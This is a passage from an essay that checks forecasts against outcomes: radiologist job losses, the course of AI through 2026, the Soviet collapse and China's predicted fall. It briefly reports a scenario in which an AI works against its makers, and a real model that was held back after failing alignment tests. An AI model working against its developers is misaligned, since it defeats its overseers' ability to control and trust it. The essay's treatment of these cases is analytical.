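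Some hospital managers think that rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, but argues that this would shift the risk onto patients. If Katz is even partly right, a change in the payment rules could quickly reduce the number of radiology jobs, even if the software did not improve.

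Hinton has explained the error in two ways. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock heard the same "off on timing" defense from political experts. It is fair for the reading of scans but much weaker for jobs, which moved in the opposite direction. By June 2026 Hinton was giving a better explanation. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and gave as his first reason that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper reading leads to more scans.

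His advice was clearly bad for someone who began training in 2017 and has since joined one of the best-paid specialties in a shortage. It is too early to know whether it was bad over a whole career, because that person may have 25 years left to work. If hospitals had followed the advice, the shortage would be worse today, because radiologists take many years to train.

### What the buyer has to change

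Solar panels are nearly identical wherever they are installed. Factories make them by the million, crews bolt them to frames, and owners connect them to an existing grid. The people who use the electricity do not have to change anything. The pace of adoption therefore depends mainly on how fast manufacturers can expand and prices fall, and both follow smooth trends. Wright's law works well for this kind of technology, and forecasters who relied on judgment underestimated how fast solar would spread.

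Electric motors were also mass-produced and falling in price, but a cheaper motor did little for a factory built around shafts and belts. The price of motors would have been a reasonable guide to how many factories bought them, but a poor one to when productivity would rise. Radiology software is a more extreme case because it costs almost nothing to copy. CheXNet was free in 2017, so its price could hardly fall further. The pace of adoption depended on regulators, insurers, payment rules and doctors' habits, which change at irregular intervals, if at all. Hinton forecast the technology reasonably well but assumed that these would change at the same speed.

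Reorganization is sometimes fast. Hospitals switched from film quickly, and Mousa notes that machines now make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. In both cases one organization controlled the whole process and needed little permission from others. Radiologists' jobs, by contrast, depend on several bodies the hospital does not control. A forecaster in 2016 could have learned more from a list of those bodies than from another test of the software's accuracy. Economists and AI researchers disagree, however, about how far such precedents apply to AI that could do much of the reorganizing itself.

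Computer-aided mammography spread to most of the United States in under ten years because clinics could add it without changing anything else and Medicare paid for it. It did almost nothing for patients. A forecaster could have correctly predicted its adoption and still been wrong to conclude from the early trials that deaths from breast cancer would fall.

A technology can also move from one group to the other. Grids absorbed solar power with little trouble while it supplied 1 or 2% of the world's electricity. At higher shares, power companies have to build storage and transmission lines, and governments have to rewrite the rules for pricing electricity. Anyone who extends the growth of the first 2,800 GW into the 2030s assumes that these changes will keep pace with panel production.

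## Forecasts of how AI would unfold, checked against 2026

Hinton's forecast covered one profession, but others have tried to forecast the course of AI as a whole, including the order in which its abilities would appear, how quickly the economy would absorb them, and how governments and the public would react. Four of these forecasts are detailed enough to check against the record up to December 2026. Two of them, published twelve days apart in April 2025, describe almost opposite futures.

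### What the forecasters claimed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single project to jump far ahead of everyone else in ability within weeks or hours, mainly because an AI able to improve its own design would become better at making the next improvement. Hanson thought that ability grows out of many small improvements and a large stock of knowledge, which rival firms copy from and sell to one another, so a project working alone would fall behind. He also expected rapid change, though. He thought software copies of human brains would probably come first and might then double the world economy every month or so.

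In *What 2026 looks like*, written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) tried a different method. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected excitement about chatbots to peak in 2023 and fade in 2024. By 2025 companies would no longer compete mainly on the size of their models: "What's cool is making them run longer." In 2026 AI assistants would finally do serious work and the stock market would go wild over them, but world economic growth would not speed up. He also expected AI-written propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories.

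Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI, and in 2025 he used the method again with more data and more help. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI automates coding completely in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and included many figures that readers could check. A later note explains that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

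The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this kind of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (15 April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They present their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and only the prediction can be scored as a forecast. As quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they predicted that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)." They expected this because companies have to turn an invention into products, people have to adopt the products, and organizations have to change around them. Developers then have to learn from that use before they can make the next advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought there were few real tasks on which AI could far surpass people, and predicted in particular that it would not clearly beat trained humans at forecasting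 political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### The order in which abilities arrived

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was very accurate about the order in which language models would develop. They went from predicting text to holding conversations, then to writing out long chains of reasoning before answering, and then to working as agents that use a computer. When Collier went through the forecast with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo said that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he was lucky to get the years so nearly right.

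He was much less accurate about the world outside the laboratories. He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, but construction ran late and the shortage got worse. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that it did so in 2022. His story has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. Propaganda never reached the scale he described, and he agrees that he basically missed on this. He had assumed that technology companies would keep steering political discussion toward the left and that conservatives would build their own internet in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies moved toward Donald Trump. A handful of people made those decisions, and nobody could have predicted them from the properties of language models.

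He correctly predicted some results but misjudged how they would come about. He expected companies to produce agents by training language models on games, especially the negotiation board game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

AI then advanced in mathematics faster than almost anyone had expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 an AI system appears to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime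 numbers from 1859. Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and is more bullish than most, had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

None of the four forecasts gave mathematics a special place. Narayanan and Kapoor offered the best basis for predicting its lead because they explained why some skills improve quickly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, overtook every human player after a few hours of training, while self-driving cars have taken about twenty years because each version has to be driven on real roads. Mathematics is more like chess because a computer can often check a proof or a numerical answer, so a laboratory can let a model try, fail and try again without waiting for customers. But they treated chess as a rare exception, and research mathematics has turned out to be another.

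They also wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest," which was reasonable at the time. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates a sharp improvement to November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. It includes the account of a programmer with nearly four decades of experience who stopped writing code by hand around then.

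Other work has changed much more unevenly. Todd reports that people used AI in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 16% of American employees use AI every day, while 47% use it less than a few times a year or never. None of the four forecasts perfectly fits an economy in which AI proves famous theorems but nearly half of employees rarely or never use it at work.

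### How fast the abilities improved

The AI 2027 team has graded its own predictions more carefully than most forecasters do. The team measures pace by dividing the time it predicted something would take by the time it actually took. For example, it expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. The valuation reached that level in October, six months after publication, so the pace was roughly one-third. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that events overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

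Progress varied widely across the predictions behind this average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Counting each prediction equally would give an average of 75% instead, but 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team preferred to average over categories. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70–90%.

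A single figure for the pace of events suits a forecast that is wrong only about speed. By late 2026 some parts of *AI 2027* had happened early, others late, and others not at all. Todd notes that *AI 2027* forecast the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. It also forecast that the Chinese government would pull the country's AI companies together into one effort in mid-2026, but its authors conceded by August that this had not happened.

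*AI 2027* was furthest off on the computing power used to train the leading models. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. But Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶, less than a fortieth of Agent-1's total. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. *AI 2027* was therefore roughly right about how capable AI would be but gave too much weight to computing power, one of the main drivers.

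Their forecast about AI speeding up its own development matters most, because everything they predict for 2027 depends on it. They predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. At the beginning of the year this looked far too optimistic. In an experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers had taken longer to do their work when they could use early-2025 AI tools. When the team first graded its predictions, it marked this one as behind schedule, mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

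The evidence changed in autumn 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) reports that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan warns that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

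METR also estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, that is an AI-driven speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that a speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

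The 1.7 is ahead of the 1.9 because the 1.7 is for all AI progress, while the 1.9 is only for software research. Suppose half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and AI speeds up only the software half. For the total to go 1.7 times as fast, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast, because ½ × 2.4 + ½ × 1 = 1.7.

This is good evidence for *AI 2027*, with reservations. The estimate has a wide range and rests partly on what staff say about their own productivity, which METR's earlier experiment gives reason to distrust. The forecasters also did not expect a speed-up this large by November. In August, even their most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. They had lengthened their forecasts during 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them again. They had nearly given up on a forecast that now looks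 close to right, so some of its accuracy must be luck.

Much of the acceleration in 2026 happened inside a few companies, which is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that each advance has to wait for the previous one to spread through the economy. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," and gave recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, as an example. That is a fair condition, but it means the forecast doesn't cover the development that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were predicting.

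Kokotajlo's group was unusual in expecting too much. Todd compared forecasts with outcomes across the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

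Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake with solar power. Tetlock's political experts made the opposite mistake, expecting too much change, so experience with political questions may have taught superforecasters to be too cautious about AI.

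### Work and jobs

*AI 2027* describes a late 2026 in which AI has taken some jobs and created others. Junior software engineers are in trouble, and people who can manage teams of AIs are very well paid. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. The two forecasts are similar on this point but differ on nearly everything that comes next.

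Early evidence suggests that young workers have felt most of the effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total employment (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Canadian government statisticians found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

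Evidence favors one forecast over another only if the two forecasts gave it different probabilities, so neither the 19% gap nor the stable totals in these studies can by themselves show whether the forecasts of rapid or slow change were better. Suppose both camps in April 2025 had put the chance of no large effect on total employment by late 2026 at 90%. Seeing no large effect would then leave the odds between them unchanged. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and Todd's 2025 article also predicted little effect on the whole economy by now, and Todd reports that there has been none on either output or employment.

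*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) gives a historian's view that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. That describes most offices reasonably well but fits software poorly. Slow adoption of a tool that needs constant help is also weak evidence of how companies will later adopt one that doesn't. Factories that installed electric motors had to wait for architects and engineers to work out new layouts. AI might do part of the planning for its own adoption, though it cannot sign off on its own medical readings or change an insurer's rules.

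Experts have long expected a large gap between AI's ability to do work and its use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years. If progress in mathematics is representative, 2047 may be much too late, but the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about the length of the gap.

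### Governments and voters

In *AI 2027*, the American government sets up formal oversight of OpenBrain in October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that the company's AI may be working against its makers. In reality, the government intervened sixteen months earlier, over models already on sale. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that an executive order in June asked companies to let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing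 system.

Kokotajlo's group correctly expected Washington to take a direct interest in individual models, but misjudged when it would do so and what would prompt it. Amalrik similarly foresaw how the Soviet republics would behave but misjudged what would prompt them to act. Sudden orders to withdraw a product are also hard to reconcile with AI spreading as electricity did, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that rules and licenses are the kind of friction they had in mind.

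In one respect, companies behaved better than in the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain sees warning signs and presses on. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies have strong business reasons not to sell AI they cannot control. The support is limited because the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and nobody outside the companies knows how one would act if holding back a model meant losing its lead.

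Public opposition also took a form that no forecaster had described. Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined 10,000 people marching against AI in Washington at the end of 2026 because they feared for their jobs. The clearest opposition came instead from people who did not want a data center nearby. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that on 3 November American voters decided 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data center construction, and nearly all of them passed. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These objections apply to any data center, whether or not it is used for AI, but they may slow AI more than a march would because AI laboratories need data centers.

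Fear of AI was also prominent. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns came to dominate public conversation in September, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whichever country won the race for superintelligence would win outright. Sinha thinks such language misdirects regulation, but it is close to what Kokotajlo's group had imagined officials using, and it was less common in April 2025. The group's numerical forecast of public attention still failed. It relied on a survey of what Americans consider the country's most important problem, and the survey's figures for AI barely moved. In August the group called this their biggest predictive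 error and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

The forecasters were also wrong about the financial markets. They predicted that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, led by AI companies. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite index was at 24,187, only about 4% above its level at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua (December 2026), *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*. Even at its October peak the index was up by less than 20%. The forecasters were right about the growth of the AI business, where revenue rose faster than they expected, but they misjudged what investors would pay for it.

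### One leap or many

The 2008 debate is the hardest to score because it concerned a stage that AI had not clearly reached by the end of 2026. Hanson has been right so far about who would be in the lead. In *AI 2027* the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Its authors estimated the gap at the end of 2025 at two months at most, and in August 2026 they judged the best Chinese models to be about six months behind the American ones. Rivals quickly copy one another's methods, as Hanson said they would. He was also right that accumulated knowledge would matter, since companies train their models on much of what people have written.

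But Hanson was wrong to expect working copies of human brains to come first, because nobody has made one. One general training method, with modest variations, has produced systems that converse, write software and prove theorems. This favors Yudkowsky, who thought a good general design could outdo a large collection of special-purpose parts. AI is also beginning to speed up AI research, as he expected, but so far this has taken months and years, has happened in several companies at once, and still depends on human researchers.

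Both men talked about AI reaching human level as though this would happen at a recognizable moment. In the autumn of 2026, AI was proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, yet it failed at more than half of the research tasks that an OpenAI employee could finish in an afternoon. Whether the change is judged to have taken weeks or years will depend heavily on whether its start is dated from those theorems or from when AI can do all of a researcher's job, which had not yet happened.

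### The scores

| Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one project leaves the rest far behind within weeks or hours | Leading companies remain within months of one another | Wrong so far on the lead, too early on the speed |
| Hanson, 2008: many firms share the progress | Rivals quickly match each advance | Right so far |
| Hanson, 2008: copies of human brains come first | Language models came first | Wrong |
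| Kokotajlo, 2021: by 2025, running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | Companies turned to long chains of reasoning and to agents | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: useful AI assistants in 2026, with no faster world growth | Both happened | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda divides the internet | Little sign of it | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
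| *AI 2027*: a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations | Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ | Much too high |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up of all AI progress at Anthropic | Right or slightly too low, on uncertain evidence |
| *AI 2027*: China centralizes its AI companies in mid-2026 | It had not by August | Wrong on the date |
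| *AI 2027*: formal American oversight in October 2027 | De facto licensing from June 2026 | Right on direction, too late |
| *AI 2027*: stocks rise 30% in 2026 | Nasdaq up about 4% by early December | Wrong |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: few tasks on which AI far surpasses people | AI solved famous problems that people could not | Losing ground |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: economic impact takes decades | No large effect on output or total employment | Consistent, but too early to score |
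| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly beat trained people at political forecasting or harmful persuasion | No decisive test | Too early to score |

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things that AI forecasts often treat as one: what the technology can do, how widely people use it, and how much it changes society. Forecasters who expected rapid progress were more accurate about ability, and those who expected delay have been more accurate about use. Both sides predicted much the same social change for 2026, so the year's events don't show which was more accurate about it. Narayanan and his colleagues have shifted their emphasis in line with these results. In 2025 they argued that both AI's abilities and its effects would develop slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative and says its effects are limited mainly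 by how fast people and organizations can change.

These verdicts come from a small and favorable sample. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous because it turned out well, and few similar stories from that time have been graded. The AI 2027 team graded much of its own forecast, although it published the figures that count against the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to test a forecaster's reliability against.

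The two April 2025 forecasts will also take different amounts of time to check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave dates, and their most dramatic claims will start to prove right or wrong within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that change will take decades could be disproved within a few years if output or employment changed abruptly, but nobody will be able to confirm it before the 2040s.

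## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the older forecasts alongside newer ones about AI. Enough time has passed to judge most of the older ones point by point. "Order" means the sequence of events, and a dash means the forecast left the point out or the point does not apply.

| Forecast | Driver | Timing | Speed | Violence | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amalrik on the Soviet Union, 1969 | Mixed: missed the economy and reform from above | Wrong: six years too early | Wrong: too slow | Wrong: far too high | Right | Right |
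| Collins on the Soviet Union, 1980–86 | Mixed: real decline, doubtful theory | Wrong: too late | Wrong: too slow | Mixed: too high for 1991 | Right | Right |
| CIA analysts on the Soviet Union, April 1991 | Right | — | Wrong: too slow | Wrong: too high | Right | Mixed: expected part of the union to survive |
| Most observers of Eastern Europe before 1989 | Right | Wrong: too late | Wrong: too slow | Wrong: too high | — | Wrong: expected Communist rule to last |
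| Forecasters of race war in South Africa, 1980s | Right | — | Wrong: too slow | Wrong: too high, and between the wrong groups | Wrong: expected war first | Wrong: expected no handover |
| Bloch on industrial war, 1898 | Right | Wrong: expected no war | Wrong: expected exhaustion too soon | Mixed: expected the attacks to stop | Right | Mixed: foresaw revolutions but no military decision |
| British air planners, 1937 | Mixed: missed better defenses | Wrong: a year too early | Wrong: too fast | Wrong: at least ten times too high | — | Wrong: expected mass panic |
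| IEA on solar power, 2009 | Mixed: left out the effect of sales on price | — | Wrong: too slow | — | — | Wrong: far too small |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | Right | Mixed: a few years early | Wrong: too fast | — | — | Wrong: jobs grew |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mixed: too much weight on computing power | Too early to score | Mixed: too fast for 2025, about right by late 2026 | Too early to score | Mixed | Too early to score |
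| Narayanan and Kapoor on AI, 2025 | Mixed: right about adoption, not about research | Too early to score | Mixed: too slow on ability | — | Mixed | Too early to score |

No forecaster was right on every point. Only five of the eleven rows show a fully correct driver, so these forecasters were often only partly right about the driving forces they are famous for identifying. Factory electricity has no row because it had no single well-known forecaster.

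### Why the forecasts went wrong

How the Soviet Union ended depended on the choices of a few people, above all Gorbachev and Yeltsin. Lipset and Bence quote the sociologist Daniel Bell, who distinguished changes that build up on their own from changes that rulers enact. Bell thought analysts could chart a slow change, such as the decline in Soviet economic growth, because it follows from measurable resources. Resources and customs limit what rulers can do, but within those limits Bell saw plenty of room for "accident, folly and simple human cantankerousness."

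Two forecasters of the 1980s allowed for more than one outcome. In 1984 the historian Richard Pipes wrote that the Soviet elite could cling to all its power and risk losing everything, or surrender some of it in the hope of keeping the rest, but he did not say which it would choose. In 1989 Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, described five possible futures, from successful reform to the breakup of the country. He thought years of inconclusive turmoil were most likely. Amalrik, by contrast, had assumed that the regime would never reform itself.

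In Eastern Europe in 1989, the outcome also depended on millions of ordinary people, whose thresholds nobody could observe. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) reports computer experiments on Kuran's model, which is meant to explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. Because cascades are rare, a forecaster who expects one wherever people hide their opinions will usually be wrong.

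In both cases, the technology improved faster than the things around it changed, which were factory buildings for electricity and insurance and payment rules for radiology.

Forecasts can also provoke responses that change the outcome. South Africa is the best-documented case, because senior officials said that the prospect of a long war had persuaded them to negotiate. Kuran (1989) saw the same difficulty with revolutions, since announcing that one is near may set it off or frighten the government into preventing it.

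The last reason is that a forecaster often tells one story where many are possible. Amalrik's essay and *AI 2027* both do this. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a forecast depends on a series of independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right drops to 64% after two steps, 51% after three, 41% after four and 33% after five. Although each step is likely to be right, a five-step forecast will be wrong somewhere about twice as often as it is entirely right. The chance that exactly one of the five steps fails is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a forecast with one mistake is more likely than a perfect one.

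A forecast's ending can be much more likely than the sequence of events it predicts. Suppose the sequence has a 33% chance of happening, and that when it fails, events still reach the same ending 30% of the time. The chance of the ending is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 53%. The war with China that Amalrik predicted never happened, but the Baltic states, Ukraine and the Caucasus still left the Soviet Union. His forecast therefore looks much better when judged by its ending than by its steps.

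### Errors in both directions

The forecasters did not all err in the same direction, so no single correction would fix their forecasts. They most consistently overestimated violence, doing so in six of the seven rows that cover it. But four of those six concern the collapse of Soviet power between 1989 and 1991 and are closer to one case than to four, and the end of the Cold War also made South Africa's settlement easier. Anyone who expected peaceful change on the basis of these cases would have been badly wrong about Yugoslavia in the same years. Bloch made the opposite error and expected too little killing in battle.

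Forecasters misjudged speed in both directions, in a roughly consistent pattern. They underestimated it where each step made the next one easier. Each march in Leipzig made the next one safer, each solar panel sold made the next one cheaper, and each republic that left the Soviet Union gave the others less reason to stay. They overestimated speed where people adapted to the pressure or where someone else had to approve the change. Londoners found shelter, wartime governments rationed food, and American insurers kept requiring a doctor's signature.

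This pattern is a useful prompt, but it comes from looking back at about ten cases, and one transition can contain both kinds of process. For example, radiology software spread quickly through hospitals while the number of radiologists kept rising.

Bloch's work is the best evidence that people can sometimes foresee how a change will unfold. Soldiers facing modern rifles had very few options, so he could infer that they would dig trenches whatever their generals wanted. He went wrong where people had more freedom, such as in deciding whether to start a war and how long to endure it. The CIA analysts who described the August coup in advance had a different advantage, because the plotters were already preparing it.

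### Collapses that came late or never

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that the cases were chosen in hindsight. Kuran searched for people who had foreseen the Soviet collapse and found only Amalrik, according to The New York Review of Books. But many writers have identified real strains in a country and forecast a collapse that came decades late or has not come.

Michel Garder was born in Russia and specialized in Soviet affairs during his thirty years in the French army. Garder (1965), in *Agonia rezymu w ZSSR*, the Polish edition of a French book, described the Soviet system as a church that had lost its god. Stalin had been the god and the Party officials were the clergy, and Khrushchev had destroyed the faith in 1956 by denouncing Stalin. Observers asked why the Party leaders dismissed Khrushchev in October 1964, but Garder thought it mattered more that they could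 do it so easily.

Garder was right about the strains on the Soviet system. Its farms could not feed the population, its leaders were fighting one another for power, and its engineers and managers increasingly wanted radical change. He wrote that an exact date was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to give, but he still set a limit. Stalin's heirs had taken eleven years to undermine the system, and he thought Khrushchev's heirs would need half as long to finish it off, which would put its end around 1970.

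Garder was wrong about the date by 21 years but predicted very well how the Soviet regime would end. He thought the most likely course was a revolution from above, led by government officials working with technical experts and perhaps part of the security service. He thought they could turn the Supreme Soviet, then a powerless parliament, against the Party and dissolve it without much disorder. He considered a military takeover the least likely outcome, expected the Eastern European regimes to fall, and did not rule out a partial breakup of the union.

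Gorbachev did shift power from the Party to an elected parliament, and Yeltsin banned the Party after the failed coup. Garder expected Eastern Europe to change after Moscow, but it changed first. He was more accurate than Amalrik, who wrote four years later, about violence and about who would act first. Even so, in *L'Agonie du regime sovietique*, an extract from the French edition, he could only hope that the Soviet peoples would escape another civil war.

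In a lecture given soon after the August 1991 coup and published as *Extrait du Bulletin : Union ou désunion soviétique*, Garder said his only mistake had been about how long the agony would last. He said he had underestimated how strongly hatred of enemies held the system together. In his account, that hatred lasted until January 1987, when Vadim Medvedev, an ally of Gorbachev, published an article that reduced the struggle with capitalism to ordinary competition. This is the "off on timing" defense that Tetlock heard from his experts, with a new driver added to explain the delay. Garder's explanation may be true, but a forecaster who can add a driver afterward can explain a delay of any length.

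In *La situation politique mondiale et perspectives d'avenir*, Garder (1967) also judged that China was already finished as a great power and was heading, sooner or later, for chaos. China was in disorder when he wrote, during the Cultural Revolution, but the Communist Party survived.

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. In *Chang's Reply*, his answer to critics that year, he listed failing state companies and banks, corruption, environmental damage, and ethnic and religious unrest, and expected collapse "within a decade and maybe within five years." Much like Kuran, he argued that people in a dictatorship hide what they think, so many apparent supporters merely tolerate the Party and would not defend it. He concluded that a few people could bring it down very fast, as protesters in the Philippines had just brought down President Estrada with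 the help of text messages.

Gordon Chang's website advertised the book with the claim that the Party "will not be running China by the end of this decade." In December 2011 he moved the date to 2012, and in 2016 he predicted a revolution without naming a year. The Party still governs China in December 2026. *Is China Cracking Up* (Levine, 2015) compared Chang with the China scholar David Shambaugh, who had announced in March 2015 that the "endgame" of Communist rule had begun. Nobody can yet prove that forecast wrong, because an endgame can last any number of years.

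Garder gave the Soviet regime five years and it lasted 26. Chang gave the Chinese regime ten years at most, and it has lasted 25 so far. Relative to his own deadline, Garder was further out than Chang is today. But because the Soviet Union did fall, people tend to credit Garder with understanding the drivers and missing only the date, and to dismiss Chang as wrong. If the Chinese Communist Party fell next year, many people would start to describe Chang as they describe Garder, although they would have learned nothing new about what Chang knew in 2001.

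Both men were also far too sure of themselves. Garder called his diagnosis categorical, and Chang called the end of the People's Republic inevitable. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), more than a quarter of the events that Tetlock's experts called certain did not happen.

### Judging the drivers without knowing the outcome

Forecasters can check part of a claim about drivers before the outcome is known. In *China and the WTO*, Lardy (2002) tested Chang's view that Chinese growth had already slumped and that joining the World Trade Organization would bring on a crisis. Because provinces exaggerated the official growth figures, Lardy used numbers that officials had no reason to inflate. Customs officers, for instance, had to hand over the tariffs due on the imports they recorded. Between 1997 and 2001, imports had risen by 70% and government revenue by 90%, which is hard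 to reconcile with a slump.

Before joining the WTO, China had cut its average tariff by more than three-quarters, and state employment had fallen by 34 million in four years. Much of the shock Chang expected had therefore already happened without bringing down the government. Lardy thought private companies would probably create enough jobs to replace those lost, and the economy then grew by about 10% a year for the rest of the decade.

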